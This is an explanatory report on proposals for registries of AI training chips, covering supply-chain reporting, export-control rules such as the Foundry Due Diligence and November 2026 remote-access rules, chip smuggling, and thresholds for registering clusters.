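# Registries of verified AI training hardware

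## What a hardware registry is and what it is meant to do

A registry of AI training hardware is a maintained record of the specialised chips used to build large AI models, listing which chips exist, who owns them and where they are. Similar registers already exist for cars, company shares and fissile nuclear material. Researchers developed detailed proposals for an AI chip registry in 2023, partly because smugglers were moving chips to buyers barred by US export law, and partly because governments had no reliable way to find out who could build the most capable models. As of early December 2026, no general public registry of AI chips appears to be in operation, though the US Congress is negotiating over a bill that contains parts of one.

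### One chip and its entry

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia buys a server holding eight Nvidia H100 processors. A registry would hold eight entries, one per chip, each listing the chip's identifier, its owner (the cloud company) and its site (a named data centre in Johor, for example). Manufacturers already tag advanced chips with unique numbers that are relatively hard to remove, according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk. A useful entry also gives the date someone last checked these facts, since an entry checked three years ago is weaker evidence than one checked last month. The registry's keeper changes the listed owner if the company sells the server, and marks a chip as retired if it burns out.

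The H100 is an AI chip, a processor that performs very large numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed for drawing images; Google makes its own kind, the tensor processing unit (TPU). Developers use AI chips mainly for training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, step by step as the model processes vast amounts of data. A large model has too many weights to fit in one chip's memory, so developers split them across hundreds or thousands of chips that constantly exchange results over fast connections. These connected chips form a cluster, and one complete training process on a cluster is called a training run.

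The size of a training run is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and an H100 chip can perform about 990 trillion of them a second at 16-bit precision. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) converts several training runs into numbers of chips. GPT-3, the OpenAI model of 2020, took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, which is about 3,640 days of work for one H100, or a year's work for ten. Google's PaLM (2022) would have needed 82 H100s for a year, and a projected run of 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need some 412,000 for the same time. These figures assume that every chip runs at its full rated speed, so real projects need more. This conversion makes a list of chips informative about AI, because anyone who knows how many chips of each type an owner has can work out the largest training run the owner could finish in a given time.

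### Registration and verification

Registration records a claim about a chip but does not verify it. For example, a Malaysian company might state that it owns a chip with a certain serial number and keeps it in Johor, and a clerk would enter that statement in the registry.

Verifying the hardware means that someone other than the owner establishes that a chip exists and has the serial number and location listed in its registry entry. In the inspections that Shavit describes, the inspector picks a chip from the list, asks the owner to produce it and reads its serial number. A match confirms that the chip is the one listed and that the owner has not secretly resold it.

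A hardware registry does not record what a chip computes, so verifying its use requires other evidence. A registered chip in its recorded location may be training a prohibited model or simulating the climate, and the two look alike from outside. Shavit proposes that chips occasionally log snapshots of the weights in their memory, which inspectors can later compare with the owner's account of the training run.

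People often confuse registries with location checks, particularly in the debate over smuggling. In *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, a 2023 working paper for the Center for a New American Security, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald wrote that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, has no reliable way of knowing where exported chips are supposed to be. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress made a complaint that sounds similar in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, writing that BIS cannot reliably know where chips end up. The first problem is the lack of a record of where chips should be, and the second is the lack of a check on where they are. A signal that places a controlled chip in Shenzhen is incriminating on its own, but one that places it in Singapore means little unless a record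 shows that its owner declared it in Johor. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, accordingly treats a central registry and location checks as separate measures that are more effective together.

### Why hardware and not data or algorithms

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, computing capacity (usually called "compute") and people to combine them. A regulator could try to track any of these. The standard case for choosing compute comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a paper by nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. They argue that compute is governable because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because a concentrated industry produces it. They also rated the other inputs and the finished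 model on these four properties.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are judgements, but there are concrete reasons for them. Large clusters are detectable because they use so much power. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a 20,000-chip H100 cluster that Amazon's cloud division announced. Each eight-chip server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the servers alone need more than 25 megawatts, and networking, storage and cooling add to that. A load of that size requires a large building, a grid connection and permits. But an owner could put a cluster underground or inside another industrial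 plant, and most large data centres hold ordinary computers yet look much the same from above as those that hold AI chips. Detectability is therefore mainly useful to a registry as a cross-check, since the registry could ask about any building that draws 25 megawatts but has no registered chips.

Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Two users also cannot have the same computing time at once. By contrast, once a researcher publishes an algorithm or a dataset, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and withdrawing the original does not remove the copies. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. A register of who holds a chip can stay accurate because the chip is in one place and only one party has it, whereas a register of who holds an algorithm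 would be out of date on the day the algorithm was published.

Compute can be measured because inspectors can count chips and look up each type's speed, memory and connection bandwidth, which lets them add up the capacity of different types. Talent is much harder to track, because nobody has a good unit for the ability of a research team and civil liberties rightly restrict how closely a state may watch the team's members. The chip industry is also concentrated, so a registry can start with a few factories instead of thousands of buyers.

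Compute is worth tracking because it affects how capable an AI system is. Sastry and colleagues point out that the compute used to train notable AI systems grew by a factor of about 350 million over thirteen years, doubling roughly every six months, and that developers paid for this because larger runs kept producing more capable models.

The argument for a registry is that training the most capable models still takes a great many chips, which can be counted. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison took the opposite view in 2023, writing that nuclear weapons were physical objects that inspectors could count, whereas the essence of AI is conceptual. They are right about algorithms and finished models. The argument for a registry is weaker for small specialised models, some of them dangerous, which need few chips. It also stops applying once a model exists because, as Shavit concedes, the weights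 can then spread undetected and run on consumer hardware. A registry therefore affects who can create a frontier model much more than who can run a copy.

### Three uses for the record

The most immediate use of a registry is to enforce export controls, for example by checking whether a chip shipped to Johor in March is still there. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Tavenner (2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*) that BIS looks for violations through trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and visits to buyers abroad. A chip may pass from a server manufacturer to a distributor to a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is an opportunity for diversion, the movement of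 a chip to an undeclared or forbidden owner, place or use. Fist and Grunewald guessed in 2023 that hundreds of controlled chips, perhaps the low thousands, would reach China that year. Tavenner reports an estimate of over 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 combined. Such figures are very uncertain because they extrapolate from the schemes that were discovered.

A registry would give BIS the list it needs to select chips at random for inspection, so it would no longer have to wait for a tip. CNAS calculated that if a million controlled chips had been exported worldwide and 10,000 of them had been smuggled, about 230 random inspections would have a 90 percent chance of revealing at least one missing chip.

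A government may also want to know which organisations in its territory control enough connected chips to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP within ninety days. That takes about 13,000 H100s running at full speed, and a registry that groups chips by owner and site would show who owns that many. The United States briefly had a similar reporting rule for whole clusters. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about any large computing cluster they acquired, developed or possessed, including its location and total computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Most AI development takes place on rented chips, so even a complete list of owners would have Amazon, Microsoft and Google near the top and leave out the customers renting from them. To identify those customers, a regulator would also need the cloud companies' customer records.

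States that agree to limit or disclose large training runs would also use the registry to check whether each party has declared all of its chips. Shavit shows that the rest of such an agreement depends on this check, because inspectors who examine only declared chips, however well, will miss a training run on a secret stockpile. He finds an encouraging precedent in the START treaties, under which Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles in exchange for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists the total number of chips in use and their location among the things that states could verify. Reliable counts might also reassure rivals that have no treaty. During the Cold War, mistaken estimates of Soviet missile numbers created pressure in Washington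 for a larger American arsenal, and Sastry and colleagues fear that unexplained investments in compute could cause a similar escalation. But a state may refuse to disclose its chip count and the addresses of its data centres because this information is strategically valuable to its rivals.

These uses call for different registries. For export control, BIS could keep a list of exported chips by itself and leave out those that stay in the United States, but a registry for domestic oversight would have to include them. A registry for an international agreement would have to cover both groups, along with any chips that governments own, and no rival of the United States would accept BIS as the keeper.

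### From proposal to legislation

The early proposals differ in the same way. Shavit, then at Harvard, wanted a "chip owner directory" that all sides could trust, run by an international consortium of governments. It was mainly meant to give inspectors a complete list to sample from, and he expected the inspections to show whether the list was still accurate. Fist and Grunewald's October 2023 plan was narrower and cheaper. BIS would register exported chips, and owners would report any resale, loss or destruction. A pilot would cost under $1 million, compared with about $11 million a year for a full inspection programme.

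Sastry and colleagues widened the idea again in February 2024. Under their international registry, chip producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer to a ledger, which auditors could use to detect diversion and assign liability. They presented this as an option to study, and said they disagreed among themselves about which of the paper's mechanisms were desirable. They wrote that before a registry was built, its designers would have to settle how an oppressive government might misuse it and whether small owners could be exempt. Asterisk described a government agency as the most plausible keeper of a registry, but allowed for an international agency, an industry association or an independent watchdog.

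Only parts of such a registry exist at the end of 2026. A BIS rule in force since 19 November extends licence requirements for advanced chips to five more countries, including Malaysia. It exempts certain American-headquartered buyers there if the exporter files reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Such licences and reports record where chips went at the time of sale, but nobody has to update that record afterwards.

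The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would go further. Its best-known provision requires a means of verifying the location of exported chips. A less noticed clause would let the Commerce Department record each covered product's current location and end user, and require licence holders to supply the information, according to a summary by the bill-tracking site PRIA. This record would amount to a registry, though it would cover only exported chips. The clause may not survive, since the text has already changed. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the department up to a year to require security mechanisms, instead of the original 180 days. In November the act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's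 *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a set of chip measures in that package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), but Congress had not yet passed it.

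## Where records can begin: the concentrated chip supply chain

The easiest place to start a registry is with the few companies that make AI chips. The eight H100s in the Malaysian company's server went through several steps before reaching Johor, and a registry could record something at each one. Nvidia designed the chips in California. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, produced them on Dutch machines and attached memory from South Korea. A server manufacturer then built them into a computer, and a distributor sold it.

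| Step | Main companies | What a registry could record |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands); Nikon (Japan) for older types | Each machine and the factory that runs it |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon (US); Huawei (China) | Chip types, specifications and orders |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea); Intel (US); SMIC (China) | Wafers and dies produced, and for which designer |
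| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | Memory stacks sold, and to whom |
| Packaging | TSMC, ASE (Taiwan); Amkor (US); about twenty smaller firms | Finished chips and their serial numbers |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron (Taiwan); Dell, Supermicro (US); many others | Which chips are in which server, and the buyer |
| Distribution | Hundreds of distributors and resellers worldwide | Each sale and delivery address |

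### From silicon to server

Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. ASML is the only company that sells machines using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which print the finest patterns, and it sold 44 of them in 2024. A registry could list every EUV machine to show which factories are equipped for the most advanced chips and give a rough upper limit on their output.

Several companies design AI chips, but Nvidia leads by a wide margin. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in January 2026 that Nvidia's chips supplied over 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with Google's and Amazon's supplying much of the rest. Most designers own no factory and order their chips from a foundry, a company such as TSMC that manufactures chips for others.

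The foundry builds many copies of a circuit on a wafer, a silicon disc 30 centimetres across, and cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. An H100 die is unusually large, so only about sixty fit on one wafer. TSMC took about 70 percent of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2025, according to the market analysts TrendForce. That figure includes simple chips for cars and appliances, and TSMC's share of the most advanced chips is higher.

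An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Three companies make nearly all of it. Counterpoint Research put SK Hynix at 62 percent of shipments in the second quarter of 2025, Micron at 21 percent and Samsung at 17 percent.

Packaging joins the die, which cannot do anything by itself, and the memory stacks on a common base. The result is a working AI chip whose serial number the manufacturer can read and report, so a chip's registry entry could sensibly begin here. Earlier records of wafers and memory would still be useful as an independent check on how many finished chips there should be.

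### What a few factories can report

Suppose TSMC reports 1,000 finished wafers of H100 dies, or about 60,000 dies. If 70 percent of the dies work, the packaging plant should turn out 42,000 chips. Each H100 uses five working memory stacks, so the plant should use 210,000 stacks. If the memory makers report that they sold the plant 250,000, someone has to explain the other 40,000, enough for 8,000 more chips. To hide chips, the plant would have to falsify its own figures and persuade a memory company, probably in another country, to falsify its figures to match.

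The weak point of this calculation is the yield, the percentage of dies that work, because it varies from month to month and foundries keep it secret. If the true yield were 75 percent instead of 70, the same wafers would produce 3,000 more chips. Over about 4,300 wafers, 13,000 H100s could go undetected within that five-point uncertainty, enough to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in ninety days at full speed. To rule this out, inspectors would need the test result for each die, or something close to it.

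Building a factory that appears in no records is much harder than hiding chips made at a known one. A leading-edge plant costs more than ten billion dollars, takes years to build, and depends on a few specialised suppliers for its machines, spare parts and repairs. A state could manage without foreign suppliers if it had its own, but at present only China is seriously trying to.

Concentration also means that fewer parties have to agree. The UN Scientific Advisory Board makes this argument about verification in general, and it applies particularly well to a registry. If Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States required the companies they host to report, those reports would cover nearly all AI chips made outside China.

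These states could also supply chips only to buyers who accept registration. The United States can already impose such conditions abroad through its foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to chips made in other countries if factories made them with certain American technology, software or equipment. Chuang (2026) reported in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* that Taiwan's economics ministry plans to align its regulations with that rule, partly to stop the island becoming a route for diverted chips and servers. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that took effect in November, BIS also warns that countries tolerating evasion may face import restrictions or new licence requirements.

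### What the factory records leave out

Information about owners is worst at the start of the supply chain, where information about total output is best. TSMC can count H100s accurately, but it sells them all to Nvidia, so its sales records don't show which ones end up with a company in Johor. Nvidia knows which server manufacturers it supplies, and a server manufacturer knows its distributors, but only the last reseller may know who operates the machine.

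The number of companies also rises sharply after packaging. To follow each chip, a registry would need reports from dozens of server makers and hundreds of distributors and resellers, some of them small firms that might close before anyone inspects them. Server makers could at least record which serial numbers went into which machine. After that, the registry would depend on buyers and sellers to report each transfer, and smugglers would have a strong incentive not to report theirs.

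A foundry's records can also be wrong about who ordered a chip. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had TSMC make dies that turned out to be for Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI chip that Huawei could not legally have ordered from TSMC. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote in August 2026 that Huawei had obtained millions of dies this way, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. A registry that relied on TSMC's reports would have counted these dies correctly but recorded the wrong owner.

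### The Foundry Due Diligence rule

After the Sophgo case, the United States issued the Foundry Due Diligence rule in January 2025, which introduced checks at fabrication and packaging, the two steps where a front company is easiest to catch. The rule, set out in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), is the closest thing to a working example of how factory-level reporting could feed a registry.

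BIS had previously told foundries to be suspicious of any product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. It found that some chips with fewer transistors were still powerful enough to need a licence, and that a customer could evade the test by ordering dies just under the limit and paying a packaging company elsewhere to combine them into something more powerful. Foundries could not always check performance themselves, because contracts sometimes barred them from analysing a customer's design and performance is hard to work out from a design file.

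The 2025 rule reverses the burden of proof. It covers logic chips, which process data rather than store it, made with manufacturing processes of the 16/14-nanometre generation or finer. When a foundry or packaging company wants to export such a chip, it must presume that the chip is a controlled data-centre processor. As originally written, the rule allowed three ways to overcome this presumption:

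- The chip's designer is on a list of approved companies or counts as "authorised".
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (a group that includes China), and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on an approved list does the work and makes the same attestation.

A foundry can estimate the transistor count without opening the design file, by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors that the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre. At 100 million per square millimetre, for example, a die reaches 30 billion transistors at 300 square millimetres. The rule adds up all the dies in a package, so splitting a large processor into two smaller dies in the same package does not lower the count. For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and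 40 billion from 2029.

BIS initially approved 24 packaging companies and 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Other designers could count as authorised if they had their headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries, had no parent company in an arms-embargoed country and agreed to let the foundry report on them. From 13 April 2026, these other designers would also have had to apply for approved status, and would have counted as authorised for only 180 days after applying. In an April rule, BIS (2026) postponed this change to 31 December 2026.

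For each authorised designer, the foundry sends BIS a quarterly report with the designer's name and address, the product names and the quantities sold. It also completes a vetting form with questions such as whether a freight company is listed as the final destination or whether anyone seems to be paying too much. BIS chose foundries because so few can make the relevant chips, and those few can help check many more designers and packagers.

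These reports would make a poor registry on their own. They leave out approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD and the large cloud companies, whose chips make up most of the world's AI computing capacity. That exemption is reasonable for a rule meant to catch front companies, but a registry would need those chips most of all. The reports also give quantities per product instead of serial numbers, and they don't cover anything after the foundry's sale. A government could fairly easily ask the same foundries and packagers to include approved designers' chips and serial numbers. Tracking chips after the sale would require reports from companies further down the chain.

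There was also doubt about whether anyone was enforcing the rule. In his August letter, Moolenaar complained that an announcement in May 2025 had left it unclear whether TSMC could send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the required checks. In June, Senators Jim Banks and Andy Kim had also urged BIS to stop foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies from ordering custom AI chips, according to Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026). They warned that this gap would "substantially undermine every other restriction" on China's access to advanced computing.

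BIS responded in November 2026 by closing both attestation routes to some designers that are neither approved nor authorised. Such a designer can no longer use either route if it or its ultimate parent company is in China, Russia or another country of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The South Korean trade press reported the details in 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, because six of the 24 approved packagers are Korean and small designers had been the main users of these routes. The aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up a shell company in Southeast Asia, keeping each order below the transistor limit and having a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make the chips.

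Under the 2025 eligibility terms, a Singaporean designer can apply for approved status only if it is not Chinese-owned. The foundry of a Chinese-owned designer would therefore need a licence even for a chip unrelated to AI. A phone processor with 20 billion transistors, for example, would previously have passed because of its transistor count. TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers within days, and Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, described a threat to chips for smartphones, televisions and cars. The new rule makes front companies easier to stop, but it also stops a good deal of ordinary trade.

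### Old figures and new factories

Many arguments for a registry repeat figures that are several years old. The UN Scientific Advisory Board wrote in 2025 that TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips. A similar figure comes from a 2021 report by Boston Consulting Group and the US Semiconductor Industry Association, which put Taiwan's share of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips at 92 percent in 2019. The 2021 report measured Taiwan's share, not TSMC's. TSMC now also makes advanced chips in Arizona, including Nvidia's, so Taiwan's share could fall while TSMC's stays the same.

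Proposals from 2023 also tended to say that fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips. That count depends on the definition of "advanced". The 16/14-nanometre limit in the Foundry Due Diligence rule covers older plants, including some owned by GlobalFoundries and UMC, that could not produce a competitive AI chip. The number of leading-edge plants is also growing. Intel began production at a new one in Arizona in 2025, and TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in June 2026 that the company was speeding up its expansion because AI demand exceeded supply, according to the Taipei Times. A registry would therefore have to inspect more sites, but it would need the cooperation of hardly any more companies, because TSMC, Samsung and Intel still own most of the leading-edge plants outside China.

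Cloud companies' own chips have diversified chip design more than chip manufacturing. Amazon opened a group of data centres in October 2025 with nearly 500,000 of its Trainium2 chips. In the same month, the AI company Anthropic announced a deal for up to a million of Google's TPUs, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. A registry that got its data only from Nvidia would miss all of these chips, but one that used foundry data would include them because TSMC makes both Trainium2 chips and TPUs.

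Chips that a company designs for its own data centres are easier to follow than Nvidia's in one way, because the company needs no resellers. But it may never sell the chips, so a registry that creates entries only when a chip changes hands would have no record of them. This is a good reason to start the record at packaging.

### Chinese production

China is the exception to the argument from concentration. Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips, and SMIC, the country's largest foundry, makes them without EUV machines. It uses older lithography machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, which costs more and ruins more dies. In December 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights found that SMIC had made a Huawei phone processor with an even finer process, so SMIC is still advancing without EUV machines, though more slowly than it would with them.

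Estimates of Chinese AI chip output vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies across the whole Ascend range. The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) may have been a tighter limit on these plans than SMIC's factories. The United States restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT, China's main HBM maker, could produce around two million stacks in 2026. Each 910C needs eight stacks, so that would be enough for 250,000 chips, plus whatever Huawei could build from its stockpile of foreign memory. Huawei has also announced its own HBM for the chips on its 2026 roadmap.

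China's AI chip industry is small compared with Nvidia. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, forecast in December 2025 that Huawei's 2026 output would provide about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's. He favours strict export controls, and his forecast depends on assumptions about SMIC's yields. But even if the true figure were several times higher, most production would still be in factories that the United States and its partners can reach.

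A registry that covered 95 percent of world chip production could still miss every chip used to train a frontier model in China. At its rated speed, Huawei's 910C performs about four-fifths as many operations a second as an H100, so 250,000 of them equal nearly 200,000 H100s. That is about fifteen times the 13,000 H100s needed for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in ninety days. Huawei's less mature software would raise the number of chips needed, but 250,000 would be enough even if the run took several times as many.

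Chinese production is also concentrated. If Beijing ever agreed to take part, reports from SMIC, a few other chip factories and a few memory plants would cover most of what the registry would otherwise miss.

### Whether using the leverage weakens it

Supporters of strict controls think that the United States and its partners should use their position in the supply chain while they have it. Their best evidence is the Sophgo case. Huawei went to considerable trouble to get dies from TSMC, which suggests that SMIC could not supply enough good ones. A check at the foundry would have cut off millions of dies at once. The shortage of memory also supports their view. If China could already replace TSMC and SK Hynix, its companies would have little reason to use front companies or stockpile foreign parts.

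Critics reply that every restriction gives China another reason to build its own supply chain, and that the leverage will be gone once it does. Sastry and colleagues list such decoupling among the risks of governing AI through compute. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the export controls a failure in May 2025 and said that his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent in about four years. Huang has an obvious commercial interest, but Chinese policy has moved toward domestic supply. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to stop using foreign AI chips, and a month later that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. The prototype had not yet made a working chip, and people involved thought 2030 was a realistic date for one.

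It is hard to say how much of this the controls caused. China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the first broad American controls on AI chips, and would probably have wanted its own EUV machine anyway. But the controls seem to have given Chinese designers a stronger reason to buy from SMIC even when TSMC's chips were better. The November rule may push companies toward SMIC more than the earlier rules did, because it affects makers of phone and car chips who had no objection to American policy and were content to stay with TSMC. SMIC can already make 14-nanometre chips, and orders from these companies would help pay for its next factory.

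Most of this evidence concerns bans, but a registry need not involve one. Instead of turning a Chinese designer away, TSMC could offer to serve it on condition that its chips were registered. The designer would then have to weigh the loss of secrecy against using a slower chip from SMIC. Many makers of phones and cars would probably accept the offer, but a military laboratory would not. The United States has used its leverage mainly to deny chips to China, so there is little evidence on how many Chinese buyers would accept registration in return for supply. Each year of denial also makes the offer less attractive, because SMIC's chips improve and Chinese buyers have less reason to expect the supply to last.

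## Deciding which hardware must be registered

Factories can report every AI chip they make, but a government still has to decide which owners must keep the entries up to date. The eight H100s in Johor might need eight entries if the registry lists individual chips, share one with the rest of the building if it lists buildings, or need none if eight chips fall below its minimum.

### Chips, clusters and data centres

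A registry can count single chips, clusters above a certain speed, or data centres above a certain power draw.

| Unit | What it catches | What it misses | Whom it burdens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single chip above a set performance | Every holder of a capable chip, even in storage | Chips sold before the registry began; large numbers of weaker chips | Anyone who buys one, including universities and film studios |
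| Cluster above a set speed | Owners who could train a large model at one site | Chips in storage; owners who keep each site below the line | Cloud companies, AI developers, large laboratories |
| Data centre above a set power draw | Large sites, even if the owner declares nothing | Small sites; the type of machine inside | Operators of ordinary data centres as well as AI ones |

A rule for single chips needs a definition of an AI chip. US export law has one based on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same score, so a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting the speed at a different precision. The main threshold for export controls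 is 4,800, just below the score of Nvidia's A100 from 2020. But the RTX 4090, a 2022 graphics card for video games, scores about 5,300. A registry that used the same threshold without an exception would have to register home computers containing that card. It could avoid this by covering only chips that manufacturers design or sell for data centres.

A registry of individual chips covers them however the owner arranges them, so a company cannot avoid registration by dividing a hall in two or leaving its servers in their boxes. But it requires many more records than a registry of clusters. The Amazon data centres with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips would need an entry for each chip, instead of a handful for the clusters. Amazon can probably generate those entries from its own inventory, so the extra work matters more to a university department with one server and no compliance staff.

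A registry of clusters has far fewer entries, and each one shows directly how large a model the owner could train. But a cluster has no natural boundary, because engineers can add racks or split a network and rejoin it later. The rule therefore has to specify how fast the connections must be, and how close together the machines must be, for them to count as one cluster. An owner near the limit can then arrange its hardware to fall outside that definition.

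Power is the easiest of these measures to check from outside. The threshold could be set at 1 megawatt, which can run 98 eight-chip H100 servers (784 chips) at 10.2 kilowatts each, or about 600 chips if cooling and networking add 30 percent. An electricity supplier could list every customer above that threshold without knowing anything about chips. But the list would include many data centres that run websites and payment systems, and it would miss a 500-chip cluster in an office basement.

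Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to tracking data centres. They argue that a secret data centre may be hard to find and that several data centres may soon be able to work as one, whereas the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. They would still monitor data centres, but would rely less on that monitoring. This priority seems right, because a power threshold is useful for finding buildings whose owners should answer questions but is a poor way to decide who belongs in the registry.

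### Thresholds in law and in proposals

Executive Order 14110, which briefly required companies to report large clusters in the United States, set its threshold at 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 101,000 H100s. The machines also had to be in a single data centre, with connections of over 100 gigabits a second, according to the definition quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024).

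BIS proposed reporting rules under the order in September 2024. Companies would have reported every quarter on large training runs and clusters, including any they planned for the following six months. The proposal raised the connection-speed threshold to 300 gigabits a second, the figure given in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). BIS never finalized the rule, which lost its basis when Trump revoked the order.

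The order's threshold was too high for its purpose. A cluster just above it, running at full speed, could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in under twelve days, and developers had to report runs of that size. Real training runs are slower because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Utilisation is the percentage of rated speed that goes into useful training, and 40 percent is a reasonable figure for a large run. At that rate, about 32,000 H100s can finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in ninety days. A company with a cluster of that size would have had to report the run but not the cluster, so the government could not have checked whether companies capable of such runs were failing to report them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, suggested that 10¹⁹ FLOP per second might be a better threshold. It also asked BIS to register the individual chips inside each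 cluster.

At the other extreme, a draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would require every cluster faster than 16 H100s to be registered. The limit is in H100-equivalents so that it also covers other chips, and a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The BIS rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026 falls between these extremes, with a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. The table converts each threshold into H100s and shows how long a cluster of that size would take to perform 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 percent utilisation.

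| Threshold | Number of H100s | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 BIS proposal: 10²⁰ operations a second | About 101,000 | 3 days |
| Future of Life Institute's suggestion: 10¹⁹ operations a second | About 10,100 | 4 weeks |
| BIS rule of November 2026: 12,000,000 TPP | 758 | 13 months |
| Data centre drawing 1 megawatt | About 600 | 16 months |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft: 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 50 years |

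The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen H100s perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at full speed and about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ at 40 percent of that speed, so they would need 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or five years, to reach even the lower limit. An unregistered cluster therefore seems harmless as long as it works alone.

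### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The BIS rule is the only one of these thresholds in force. Unlike the others, it measures the computing power that a data centre supplies to certain customers, regardless of the data centre's size.

American export law used to control who received a chip but largely ignored who used it over the internet. BIS concluded in 2009 that its export rules did not cover supplying computing power through the cloud, and confirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not legally buy an H100 could therefore rent one in Malaysia. One supplier, Megaspeed International, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies, according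 to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026).

Under the new rule, a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The law firm Perkins Coie lists 22 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, so a Chinese group cannot avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS reviews applications case by case and expects exporters and data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

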